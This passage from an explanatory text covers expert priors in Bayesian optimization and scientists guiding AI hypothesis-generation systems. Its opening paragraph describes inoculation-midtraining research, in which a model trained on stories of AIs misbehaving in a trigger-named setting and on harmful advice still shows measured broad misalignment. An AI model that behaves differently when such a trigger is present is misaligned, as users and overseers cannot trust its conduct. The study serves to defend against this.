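O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental triggers by combining inoculation prompting with midtraining. They invented a word for a quarantined setting and trained a model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that setting. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt placing it in that setting. Without the word in its prompt, the model showed broad misalignment in 17 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for a model not trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as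 well, and prompts that resembled the training prompt still brought back some misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant that teaches the model a new word for the unwanted trait and deletes the word before anyone uses the model, which should make the trigger harder to activate.

Both blocking methods require people to notice the unwanted explanation first. Someone who hasn't noticed that every husky in the training pictures stands on snow can't use either method. For inoculation, a rough idea can be enough. The instruction about malice worked even on data that contained only eccentric tastes in art and music, but someone had to suspect that the model would learn malice. Removing a concept also requires finding it inside the network. Midtraining doesn't require developers to foresee the wrong explanation, but to keep the clerks loyal to the charter, they would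 have had to find 164 bad examples among 8,192.

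## Expert advice in the search for the best experiment

Midtraining and inoculation prompting affect what a model learns from data that developers already have. Scientists and engineers also have to decide which data to collect, and an expert's advice can save them a lot of time. Making and testing a prototype battery cell takes at least a week, so a chemist's advice on which electrolytes to try may save months, or waste months if it is wrong.

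### How Bayesian optimization works

*Bayesian optimization* is a method for finding the best setting in few trials. Suppose a chemist wants the mixture of solvents that conducts best. After a few starting trials, the program repeats three steps.

It fits a *surrogate model*, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. A Gaussian process predicts the result for every untested mixture as a mean m and a standard deviation s. The standard deviation is small near tested mixtures and large far from them.

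The program then gives each candidate a score, using an *acquisition function*. The most common one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, f*, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

$$\text{EI} = (m - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m-f^*}{s}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The chemist then tests the candidate with the highest score, and the program adds the result to its data.

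Suppose the best conductivity so far is 10. The surrogate predicts 10.2 for one mixture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 9.5 for another, with a standard deviation of 2. Their scores are 0.22 and 0.57, so the program proposes the second mixture, which will probably be worse than the best so far but could be much better.

A Gaussian process already contains a prior, mostly about how smoothly results change from one setting to the next. Experts seldom know much about that, but as Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) point out in *πBO*, they more often know where good settings lie. Many engineers know, for instance, that the Adam training algorithm tends to work best with a learning rate near 0.001. A standard program can't use this knowledge and may use some of its few trials on settings any engineer would avoid. This may be one reason Bayesian optimization accounted for less than 7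 percent of all tuning in a survey of papers from two machine-learning conferences.

An expert can restrict the search to a promising region, but the program then cannot find a better setting outside it. Softer methods let the program search the whole space. *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) groups these methods by how they limit the damage from a wrong belief. Some reduce the belief's influence on a schedule, while others let evidence outweigh it, test it, or cap its influence.

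### Fading the belief on a schedule

In π-BO, the method of Hvarfner and colleagues, the expert supplies a distribution π(x) for where the best setting lies. It has to be positive everywhere, as Cromwell's rule requires. At trial n, the program multiplies the ordinary score a(x) by a power of this prior:

$$\text{score}_n(x) = a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

The user chooses β to express confidence in the prior. Hvarfner and colleagues set it to a tenth of the planned number of trials in their experiments. Suppose 50 trials are planned, so β is 5, and the expert considers one setting nine times as plausible as another. The table shows how much the prior multiplies the favoured setting's score relative to the other's.

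| Trial | Exponent β/n | Advantage of the favoured setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59,049 times |
| 5 | 1 | 9 times |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.2 times |

At first the expert practically decides where to look, and by the end the data do.

A good prior can greatly speed up the search. On one image-classification task, π-BO did better after four trials than standard Bayesian optimization did after 50. Its prior was centred on published default settings, which came from earlier tuning. Hvarfner and colleagues also tested π-BO with a narrow prior in the worst region of the search space, and it roughly caught up with the standard method within 100 trials.

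They proved that π-BO's worst-case loss at trial n is at most C times that of the standard method, where

$$C = \left(\frac{\max \pi(x)}{\min \pi(x)}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and C approaches 1. This proves a *no-harm guarantee*, meaning that bad advice can worsen the search's long-run rate of progress by at most a constant factor.

Early on, though, C can be very large. For example, a search over five settings might use a bell-shaped prior centred in each range, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, which is about the width Hvarfner and colleagues used. The density at the centre is then about 22,000 times that in the corners. With β at 5, C is 148 at the tenth trial and still 2.7 at the fiftieth. The actual loss will usually be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one.

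The schedule also fades the prior at the same rate whether the expert was right or wrong, which may be too slow for a bad prior. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, calculate that where π is 0.01, the effect would take over 10,000 trials to disappear. Their method, DynaBO, lets users add new priors during the search and divides β by the square of the number of trials since each one was added. If β is 5, a π of 0.01 multiplies a setting's score by 0.79 after ten trials, compared with 0.1 under π-BO.

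An expert's belief can also enter through the surrogate model. *Incorporating Expert Priors into Bayesian Optimization via Dynamic Mean Decay* (2026) builds the belief into the Gaussian process's starting predictions, then gradually reduces its influence.

### Letting evidence outweigh the belief

A schedule adjusts the weight of the expert's prior according to the number of trials, whereas Bayes' rule would use their results. *Prior-guided Bayesian Optimization* (2020) comes closer to Bayes' rule by combining the prior with a model of the data into a "pseudo-posterior", which is used to choose the next trial. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner and colleagues, 2024) builds the expert's belief into the surrogate model, so it can also use other kinds of belief, such as a guess at the best achievable result.

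CoExBO, which Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Looping in the Human*, doesn't require the expert to state a distribution at all. The expert looks at pairs of candidates and says which is more promising, and a second Gaussian process learns a preference score from these choices. At each setting, the program averages the two models' predictions, giving the expert's model the weight

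$$w = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \gamma t^2 \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_S^2}$$

where σ_S² is the surrogate's variance, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's model, t is the trial number and γ sets the speed of fading. Adachi and colleagues used a γ of 0.01. If both models are equally uncertain about a setting, the expert's weight is 50 percent at the first trial, 33 percent at the tenth and 4 percent at the fiftieth. But if trials nearby have cut the surrogate's variance to a tenth of the expert model's, the weight at the tenth trial is only 8 percent. So a wrong belief about a region loses most of its influence once the chemist has tested something there.

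Four battery researchers used CoExBO to look for electrolytes that conduct well. At each step, the program showed them its ordinary candidate and one that took their preferences into account, explained how each ingredient had affected the scores, and let them choose. They reached the same accuracy as standard Bayesian optimization 2.8 times as fast on one problem and 12.5 times as fast on the other. One participant relied heavily on the program's suggestions at first, but the explanations reduced this reliance. Another kept following their own preferences even when the surrogate model had become better than they were, and the explanations did little to change this.

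### Testing the belief and rejecting it

Instead of waiting for a bad prior to lose influence, a program can try to detect it. When a user of DynaBO supplies a prior, the program samples settings around the expert's favourite and around the best setting found so far, and compares their average acquisition scores. It accepts the prior only if

$$\text{average score near the expert's favourite} - \text{average score near the best so far} \;\ge\; \tau$$

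A higher threshold τ rejects more bad priors but also more good ones. Fehring and colleagues expect programs to use the test as a warning that the user can overrule. The user could then keep a good prior that the test rejected because of a poor surrogate, but someone like the stubborn battery researcher could also keep a bad one.

DisCoMBO, from Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting (2026), uses a different surrogate, a *probabilistic circuit*, which combines many simple distributions into a joint model of settings and results. The program draws a setting from the expert's prior and scores it from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the settings the model associates with the best result so far. If the score is below a threshold, the program ignores the advice for that trial. As a second safeguard, the chance of using the prior shrinks by a constant factor with each trial.

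Both tests depend on the surrogate, which has the least data at the start, when expert advice would be most useful. DynaBO can accept advice to explore a new region because its acquisition function rewards uncertainty. DisCoMBO's score, however, measures resemblance to what has already worked, so it could reject correct advice to try a region unlike any tested so far.

### Bounding the belief's influence

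HAPBO doesn't fade the belief or judge whether it is right. Giroux and colleagues limit how much it can change a score from the first trial to the last, by multiplying each candidate's ordinary score by

$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

In this formula, π(x) is a rating from 0 to 1, and α, also between 0 and 1, is the trust placed in the expert. If α is 0.6, M is 0.4 for a setting the expert considers hopeless and 1 for an ideal one.

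Suppose candidate A has an ordinary score of 0.20 and an expert rating of 0.1, while candidate B has an ordinary score of 0.15 and an expert rating of 0.9.

| Candidate | Ordinary score | π | M | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.092 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.141 |
| B, after disappointing trials nearby | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.075 |

B wins at first because of the expert's rating. When data from similar settings cut B's ordinary score to 0.08, A wins, although the expert's opinion and its weight are unchanged. With an α of 0.6, a setting rated 0 will beat one rated 1 if its ordinary score is more than 2.5 times as high. No candidate with a positive score is ever ruled out, but the program can't propose anything outside the search space.

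Giroux and colleagues cap α at 0.9, so M is never below 0.1. They prove that bad advice can then worsen the usual bound on the loss by at most a factor of ten when the program uses expected improvement and the measurements contain no noise. The factor is 1/(1 − α(1 − π*)), where π* is the expert's rating of the truly best setting. It is about 2.2 if α is 0.6 and π* is 0.1. If the expert gives the best setting a rating of 1, the factor is 1, however wrong the other ratings are.

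The expert can describe the belief in ordinary language. Before the search, a language model translates this description once into a restricted vocabulary of shapes and penalties, and a fixed program computes π from the translation. Part of α comes from the language model's stated confidence. This is a weak point, because when Riegler and colleagues asked language models for priors, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the priors.

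*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024) limits the expert's influence by restricting the options. At every step, the program lists a few candidates that score well and differ from one another, and the expert picks one. In simulations with two settings and no measurement noise, the expert had to pick the best candidate about 75 percent of the time to beat the standard method. When noise was 5 percent of the range of results, choosing at random from four candidates was as good as the standard method. An expert who seems to help in a noisy experiment may therefore be adding only variety.

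### Experts who only accept or reject

Many experts can tell when a proposed experiment is pointless, even if they can't say which experiment would be best. In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) introduce COBOL, an algorithm that requires experts only to accept or reject proposed experiments.

The algorithm looks for the setting with the lowest value, such as the lowest cost. Its surrogate gives each setting a range that very probably contains the true value. The *ordinary candidate* is the setting whose range reaches lowest. A second model uses the expert's answers to estimate how likely the expert is to reject a setting. The *expert-backed candidate* minimizes a weighted sum of the lower end of the setting's range and an optimistically low estimate of how likely the expert is to reject it. The weight on the expert's opinion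 rises when the second model predicts that the expert would reject the current candidate, and falls otherwise.

The program considers the expert-backed candidate only if it meets two conditions. The lower end of its range must be no higher than the smallest upper end of any setting's range, because otherwise it can't be the best. The surrogate must also be uncertain enough about it that the standard deviation at the ordinary candidate is at most η times the standard deviation at the expert-backed one, where η is usually 3.

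Suppose the ordinary candidate's cost lies between 2 and 14, and the smallest upper end of any range is 8. The table shows what happens to three possible expert-backed candidates.

| Range of the expert-backed candidate | Could it be the best? | Uncertain enough? | Candidate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11 | yes | yes | expert-backed |
| 9 to 15 | no | yes | ordinary |
| 6.5 to 8.5 | yes | no | ordinary |

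The last candidate fails because its range is only a sixth as wide as the ordinary candidate's, so testing it would yield little new information. Rejecting such candidates stops a confident expert from repeatedly sending the search to the same familiar region.

If the expert-backed candidate meets both conditions, the program may ask the expert to accept or reject it. If the expert accepts, the program runs the trial. Otherwise it looks for another candidate. If the candidate fails either condition, the program runs the ordinary candidate without asking the expert.

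The two conditions produce the no-harm guarantee. A candidate that passes both can be much worse than the best setting only if the surrogate is very uncertain about it, and a trial there removes much of that uncertainty. The total loss over all trials therefore has a limit that holds whatever the expert believes, even if the expert is trying to sabotage the search. Xu and colleagues give the extra constant factor as (2+η)/4, which is 1.25 when η is 3. A larger η increases both the possible benefit from a good expert and the possible loss from a bad one. Xu and colleagues don't prove that good advice speeds up the search, and they argue that it may be impossible to guarantee both speed and robustness.

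They also prove that questions to the expert become rare. The program asks only when its model of the expert is more uncertain about the answer than a set limit, and each answer reduces the uncertainty about similar settings. The number of questions therefore eventually grows more slowly than the number of steps.

The questions may take a long time to level off. For the simplest type of surrogate, the upper limit on the number of questions grows with the cube of the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies it by eight. For the more flexible type used in the experiments, with four settings to adjust, the power is 15 instead of three, and the same increase multiplies the limit by over 32,000. Simulations of about 200 steps provide better evidence, since the questions did level off in them.

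Those simulations used an artificial expert on a standard test problem with four settings. Xu and colleagues varied the expert's accept and reject labels from informative to random to deliberately wrong. More accurate labels made the search faster. With random or wrong labels, it progressed about as fast as standard Bayesian optimization over 40 trials.

For battery design, Xu and colleagues recruited four people with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. Each labelled 50 random electrolytes per task before seeing any results, and a model fitted to those labels replaced the expert during the search. Two tasks involved a standard electrolyte and a variant with one solvent changed. The other two involved newer materials, a polymer composite and an ionic liquid, which Xu and colleagues expected the experts to know less about.

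On the first two tasks, COBOL did better than every method it was compared with. For the variant, the experts choosing experiments by themselves also beat standard Bayesian optimization. On the newer materials, the experts' own choices were worse than random ones, and COBOL performed about as well as the standard method. These tasks are a better test than artificial labels because the mistakes were ones that real specialists make. But a model built from 50 answers can't learn from results during the search the way a person would.

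### Tests with deliberately wrong advice in 2026

Giroux and colleagues tested HAPBO on 40 machine-learning tuning tasks. With sensible priors from a language model, its average final loss was 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for standard Bayesian optimization. They then gave every method a description that pointed to the worst known settings for each task. HAPBO fell behind early, then recovered better than all but one of the other methods that used the advice. It was catching up with random search, the best of the methods without advice.

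They also compared HAPBO's multiplier with π-BO's. The two ended up equal with good priors, but HAPBO's was more robust with misleading or mediocre ones. This is consistent with the formulas, since only π-BO's multiplier can be enormous in the first few trials.

In another test, methods using the prior did better than those without it, even though the function it described had a correlation of only 0.1 with the true one. This is weak evidence that inaccurate priors are safe, because a prior with a correlation near zero is mostly uninformative, and this one still described the right family of functions. A prior concentrated in the wrong region does more damage.

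Seng and colleagues built misleading priors for DisCoMBO around settings that performed badly. The program recovered over time even when they made it accept such a prior at the start, and it also coped with good and bad priors that arrived in turn. Its test distinguished good priors from bad ones more accurately than DynaBO's, but they measured this after 10, 20 and 30 percent of the trials, which in a search of 20 trials would mean after two, four and six results. Even without a prior, DisCoMBO performed slightly worse than the standard methods on a wind park layout task, where every setting is continuous.

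Experiments are especially scarce in fusion research. Facilities that compress fuel pellets with lasers can typically fire five to ten shots a day, on only a few days a year. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes HL-MBO, a method that combines expert preferences with a surrogate model already trained on related tasks. Two physicists gave their preferences on 100 pairs of laser pulses in about an hour. In simulated tests, HL-MBO found the best pulse in four shots, while the other methods needed nine.

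To test bad advice, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues had a simulated expert compare pairs only from the worst part of the search space. HL-MBO performed worse but still beat CoExBO, and on most tasks it matched a method that learns from related tasks without expert help. This test was fairly mild because it restricted which pairs the expert compared but did not reverse the answers. A separate test lowered the accuracy of the answers, but only from 100 percent to 50, which is guessing. Neither test shows what happens when an expert is consistently wrong. Training on related tasks probably also accounts for some of HL-MBO's robustness, and a laboratory working on something entirely new wouldn't have that training.

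### When only 15 trials are affordable

A wrong prior that uses up five trials hardly matters in a search of 1,000 trials, but it takes up a third of a search of 15. Both searches can satisfy the same no-harm guarantee, because it concerns the long-run rate.

Constant factors also matter more than they seem to. The proofs for π-BO and HAPBO build on a result for expected improvement in which, ignoring logarithms, the bound on the loss shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of trials and d is the number of settings. With five settings, offsetting a factor of two takes 2⁵, or 32, times as many trials, and offsetting HAPBO's maximum factor of ten would take 100,000 times as many. These are worst cases, and real searches usually do much better, but the proofs offer little assurance for a search of only 12 to 20 trials.

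CoExBO illustrates the problem. Adachi and colleagues proved that it does no harm when γt² is much larger than 1, but with their γ of 0.01, γt² only reaches 1 at the tenth trial. In battery tests by Xu and colleagues, CoExBO struggled on the newer materials, where the experts' advice was poor, even though those searches ran for 40 trials. HL-MBO fades the expert's influence in the same way, with a γ of 0.1. If its two models are equally uncertain, the expert still has 22 percent of the weight at the fifth of ten shots. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues state explicitly that "no-harm" refers only to long-run behavior.

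Good advice can still help when only a few trials are possible. Giroux and colleagues report gains with 12 to 20 trials on two practical problems: stimulating the motor cortex of rats to produce muscle responses, and designing a solar power plant. In the rat experiment, a prior from a language model alone brought no improvement, but adding one informative sentence from a human expert let HAPBO reach the standard method's final performance in less than half the trials. On the solar plant problem, HAPBO's final result was less than 0.1 percent better than the standard method's. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that with few trials, HAPBO with a misleading prior can still perform worse than a method with no prior.

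From the first trial, HAPBO's bound guarantees that the chosen candidate's ordinary score is at least 1 − α times the highest available. With an α of 0.3, each trial gives up at most 30 percent of the expected improvement. A cautious user can therefore limit the harm from bad advice in advance, as measured by the surrogate. With only two or three results, though, the surrogate's scores are unreliable.

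With 15 trials, people have to decide how far to trust the expert before the data can help much. In the battery experiments, the same four specialists gave useful advice on electrolytes close to those they knew but did worse than chance on the new ones, so it may help to ask how closely a new problem resembles ones the expert has already solved.

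## Scientists guiding AI systems that generate hypotheses

Bayesian optimization chooses among settings in a fixed space, such as all mixtures of four solvents, and can score a mixture that no chemist has considered. But a hypothesis can't be scored until it has been stated. For example, nobody could test whether autoimmune disease involves genes that both influence and respond to many other genes until a person or a program thought of grouping genes that way.

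Many AI research systems use a language model to propose hypotheses and write code that tests them on existing data. The model's tendency to propose some hypotheses and not others is part of the system's prior. A scientist who guides the system can change the order of the tests, as in Bayesian optimization, but can also add a hypothesis that the model would never have proposed.

### Where people intervene

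Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort 19 AI research systems by the main way people give them feedback. In seven, people set the question and judge the finished product. Four let people comment between stages, four ask them about the research plan, and four let them interrupt at any time.

Scientists give Google's Co-Scientist an objective, then steer it with comments between stages as it generates hypotheses, makes them compete in debates and revises them. Emami and colleagues credit it with experimentally validated discoveries in drug repurposing and antimicrobial resistance. They cite no comparison with unguided runs, so these successes don't show how much the steering contributed.

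Other systems give people different roles. In MOOSE-Copilot, a scientist can supply starting ideas, choose which hypothesis to develop and criticize the drafts. In HLER, a system for economics, a researcher picks one of the model's proposed questions and later decides whether the resulting paper is good enough to publish. DiscoveryAgent lets a scientist edit or replace the hypothesis before each round of research.

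### When guidance adds new findings

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives a mathematical model of what scientists' guidance can add. In the model, an AI system generates N hypotheses per round, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the accepted ones influence what the system generates next. Let M be the probability that a generated hypothesis is both true and not yet discovered, and r the probability that the verifier accepts such a hypothesis. When discoveries are rare, the system makes about N·r·M of them per round.

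Human help multiplies this number by

$$A = \frac{M'}{M}\cdot\frac{r'}{r}\cdot\left(1+\frac{N_H\, r_H\, M_H}{N\, r'\, M'}\right)$$

The first factor is *guidance*, which redirects the system and so changes M to M′. The second is *verification*, in which human review changes r to r′. The third is *generation*, in which the expert contributes N_H hypotheses. Each is true and new with probability M_H, and the verifier accepts the true ones with probability r_H.

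Suppose a system generates 1,000 hypotheses per round, one in 1,000 is true and new, and the verifier accepts half of the true, new ones. The system averages 0.5 discoveries per round. An expert's guidance raises the share that are true and new to four in 1,000, and her review raises the share of those accepted to 80 percent, which gives 3.2 discoveries. She also adds ten hypotheses of her own, each with a 5 percent chance of being true and new, which yield another 0.4 at the same acceptance rate. The total is 3.6, or 7.2 times the original rate. Guidance contributes a factor of 4, verification 1.6 and generation 1.125.

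Guidance adds findings only if it raises M, which the definition doesn't guarantee. An expert who steers the system towards well-studied questions might raise the share of hypotheses that are true from 10 to 30 percent but cut the share that are both true and new from 1 to 0.5 percent. The system would then look more reliable but make half as many discoveries.

Guidance matters most when the system can't reach a finding by itself. If a hypothesis lies outside the system's support (the hypotheses it gives nonzero probability) and retraining never widens that support, generating more hypotheses won't help. Language models give almost any sentence some probability, so Avestimehr and colleagues suggest looking at *effective support*, the hypotheses a system can generate with a realistic budget. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion is out of reach for a system that generates a thousand.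 They prove that guidance enlarges the reachable set if it adds a true hypothesis from outside that set and keeps everything already in it. If an expert's guidance only replaces some reachable hypotheses with others, it may lose as much as it gains.

They therefore recommend that experts propose hypotheses while M is large, redirect the system when M is small, and check results when the system can't recognize a true finding. They present this as a design principle rather than a theorem. The framework is theoretical and includes no measurements from real systems.

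The formula also leaves out the important work reviewers do in rejecting false hypotheses, because r counts only true hypotheses that the verifier accepts. This work becomes more important as discoveries get rarer. Suppose 90 percent of a system's hypotheses are false, and the verifier accepts 1 percent of the false ones and 80 percent of the true ones. If 10 percent of the hypotheses are true and new, about 10 percent of the newly accepted findings are false. If only 0.1 percent are true and new, the share rises to 92 percent.

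### DiscoveryAgent

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. Within a round, a language model plans the analyses and other agents carry them out, usually without human input. The system adds the results to a written memory, which another model reads to propose the next hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan.

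The scientist can accept a proposal, edit it, ask for new proposals or write a different hypothesis. She can also give general instructions, such as "avoid causal language". Before deciding, she can question an *audit agent*, which searches the complete record of the research for the evidence behind a claim.

Queen and colleagues compared steered and autonomous runs on one task, predicting how mutations affect proteins. They measured how well each run's predictions ranked the mutations in each of 217 sets of experiments. A machine-learning scientist steered one run towards training a model directly on the measured effects, while the autonomous run combined scores from existing models. The median rank correlation was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without, and the steered run did better on 134 of the 217 sets.

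This difference may not come from the steering. The steered run used Claude Opus 4.6 to write and run code for its first eight rounds, while the autonomous run used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. In a simpler coding agent, Opus scored 0.530 and Sonnet 0.505, a gap larger than the one between the two runs but not statistically significant. The research budgets also differed, and Queen and colleagues don't attribute the advantage to steering alone. Their statistical test compares the two final models across proteins, so it can't show whether another scientist's steering would help in another run.

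Queen and colleagues also present three case studies. Experts steered the system in all three, with no autonomous run for comparison. Working with an astronomer, the system built a model that identifies nearby galaxies better than an earlier model. Working with an economist, it found that in 2023 the poorest quarter of insured Florida homeowners spent 6.6 percent of their income on insurance, while the richest quarter spent 1.2 percent. The economist repeatedly had to correct the system for drawing causal conclusions from data that could only support a description. Queen and colleagues attribute this tendency to the language models' priors.

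In the third case, a computational biologist and DiscoveryAgent studied "relay genes", which influence many other genes and also respond to many. These genes turned out to be more likely than others to have links to autoimmune disease. The researchers also asked Claude Code to list 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one combined the two properties, and later analyses didn't support its specific prediction. This suggests that the idea was not obvious for a language model. However, DiscoveryAgent had received several rounds of test results and Claude Code had not, so those results may have led to the idea whether or not the biologist contributed.

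An audit after the genetics study found that in one round the system had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD", which undermined that round's conclusion. To measure how well people catch such mistakes, the researchers inserted 36 errors into a paper the system had written and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. The four reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, and the four without one found an average of 0.25. The second group couldn't use any AI tools, so the experiment measures how much AI helps people check research, not how much people's guidance improves it.

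### A simulated expert who knows the answer

An and Yang (2026) compare guided and unguided runs more systematically in *MOOSE-Copilot*. They gave the system the research questions from 51 published papers and measured *recall*, the share of each paper's actual hypothesis that the system recovered. A language model played the expert. They showed it the correct hypothesis and told it to criticize the system's attempts without revealing the answer.

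| Guidance | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Starting ideas | 15.4% |
| Starting ideas, system chooses which hypothesis to refine | 12.7% |
| Starting ideas, expert chooses which hypothesis to refine | 18.3% |
| The same, with four rounds of ordinary feedback | 21.0% |
| The same, with four rounds of strong feedback | 27.0% |

Choosing the right hypothesis to refine made a large difference. Feedback quality mattered more than quantity. With ordinary feedback, recall was 22.0 percent after one round and no higher after four, while strong feedback raised it from 23.1 to 27.0 percent.

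An and Yang call these results an upper bound. A real scientist doesn't know the answer and may steer the system away from it, but An and Yang did not test mistaken advice. The measure also credits the system for recovering published hypotheses, whereas M in the NOVA framework counts only new ones. Even with an adviser who knew the answer, the system recovered only about a quarter of it, so good guidance may not make up for a generator that seldom produces the right ideas.

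In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) report that a language model proposed far more feasible research questions when it first received an inventory and statistical profile of the dataset. With this information, 69 of its 79 questions (87 percent) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41 percent) when it received only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. The infeasible questions often needed variables that the dataset lacked. A program can collect the inventory and profile without an expert, so this improvement doesn't come from human guidance.

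A researcher chose the question in all 14 of HLER's runs, so the experiment can't show what that choice added. The papers' average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 during revision, but the same language model wrote and scored them.

### Searching for surprising results

Without a scientist to guide it, a system needs another way to choose which hypotheses to test. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much a test changes the system's beliefs.

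The program measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis by prompting it n times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. If k of the answers are yes, the prior is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k). The program then tests the hypothesis on the data, includes the result in the prompt, collects another n answers and combines them with the first n to get the posterior. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The program counts a result as surprising only if the mean belief also reaches or crosses 0.5.

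The table shows three cases with ten questions before the test and ten after.

| Yes answers before | Yes answers after | Mean before | Mean after | Surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | yes |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | no |
| 0 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.45 | no |

In the last case the model's answers almost completely reversed after the test, but the method gives the earlier answers as much weight as the later ones. If the model rejects a hypothesis every time before the test, the result counts as a surprise only if the model accepts the hypothesis every time afterwards. The method can therefore miss a surprise where the model was most confidently wrong.

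The program arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, but also tries branches it has explored little. The model's prior therefore determines both what counts as a discovery and where the program looks next. A fact that every specialist knows counts as a discovery if the model had rated it unlikely, while the first good evidence for a popular but untested belief does not count if the model had already rated that belief likely.

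Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 percent more results that surprised the language model, GPT-4o, than other search strategies using the same model. All of the strategies were unguided. In a separate study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67 percent of the results that surprised the model also surprised human experts.

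A result that surprises experts may be wrong. The system writes the code for its own tests, and a bug in that code can easily produce a result that nobody expected.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) criticizes AutoDiscovery for never updating the prior during the search. Once the system has found a surprising relationship, minor variations on it can keep counting as new surprises. This exaggerates progress and draws the search back to regions it has already exhausted. The paper proposes letting earlier findings change the model's beliefs about later hypotheses.

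That remedy requires language models to update their beliefs sensibly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, conclude that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific work. But a correct update from a poor prior can still give a poor measure of what would surprise a scientist. Priors elicited from experts could replace the model's, directing the search toward results that would surprise the field. Agarwal and colleagues consulted experts only to judge the results.

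### Comparing the team with each member alone

Emami and colleagues argue that researchers should study the scientist and the AI system as a pair. They describe the value of working together as

$$U = \text{collaboration advantage} - \text{collaboration cost}$$

The advantage of having a scientist steer an AI system is how much better the two do together than the better of them does alone. Measuring it takes three runs of the same task: the scientist alone, the system alone and the two together. The experiments with DiscoveryAgent, MOOSE-Copilot and HLER don't include all three, and none of them measures how much of the scientist's time and attention steering takes.

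In a small experiment, Emami and colleagues gave an AI agent based on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Even when encouraged to use the tool, the agent asked only one question across all ten tasks. When required to ask a question before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so interruptions may hurt performance, but the experiment didn't test whether a scientist's answers would make up for that.

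Two successful collaborations show that an expert can catch an AI system's serious errors. In one, a physicist used GPT-5 to model how fusion burn spreads through fuel, and had to notice when it replaced full calculations with rough approximations. In the other, a theorist worked with Gemini 3 Pro to write up a mathematical result and corrected a false assumption in one of the lemmas. Neither collaboration included a comparison run, and published accounts are more likely to describe collaborations that went well.

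Human studies are expensive, so Emami and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as measuring how much a scientist changes the system's drafts, or having a stronger language model play the scientist. MOOSE-Copilot's evaluation shows that a simulated scientist with access to the answer gives unrealistically good advice. One without access was probably trained on much the same text as the system and may rate the same hypotheses as implausible, which would make it a poor substitute for a person whose knowledge the system lacks.

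## How a prior can keep a system from noticing something

If neither a language model nor the scientist guiding it proposes a hypothesis, nobody tests it, and the results contain no sign that anything is missing. This is an example of *narrowing*.

A prior can narrow a search even when every statement in it is true. The cook who told a search program to start near 230 degrees may have been right that bread bakes well there, and every result the program collects may be accurate. But if the program never tries 190 degrees, it can miss a better loaf, and checking the cook's claims one by one wouldn't reveal the loss. This differs from hidden bias, as in the case of the engineer who trusted a faulty blood pressure cuff and gave the clinic a wrong answer that more readings from the same cuff couldn't correct.

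### Three ways to lose a finding

A prior can give a possibility zero probability. Tom, who ruled out success rates above 0.5, could never conclude that the rate was 0.6. People seldom assign a zero as openly as Tom. More often they do it while setting up the problem, when they choose which ingredients to list or what range a setting can take. Giroux and colleagues point out that some search methods use a language model's advice to remove regions from the space of settings, and that the program can never return to them.

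A system can also give a possibility some prior probability and never test it. Cromwell's rule against zero probabilities doesn't help much here. Giving higher rates a prior probability of one in a thousand would have fixed Tom's problem, because every trial he saw provided evidence about those rates. But a chemist's trials in a nearly neutral solution provide little evidence about what happens in strong acid, so a small prior probability for the acid stays small until somebody runs the experiment.

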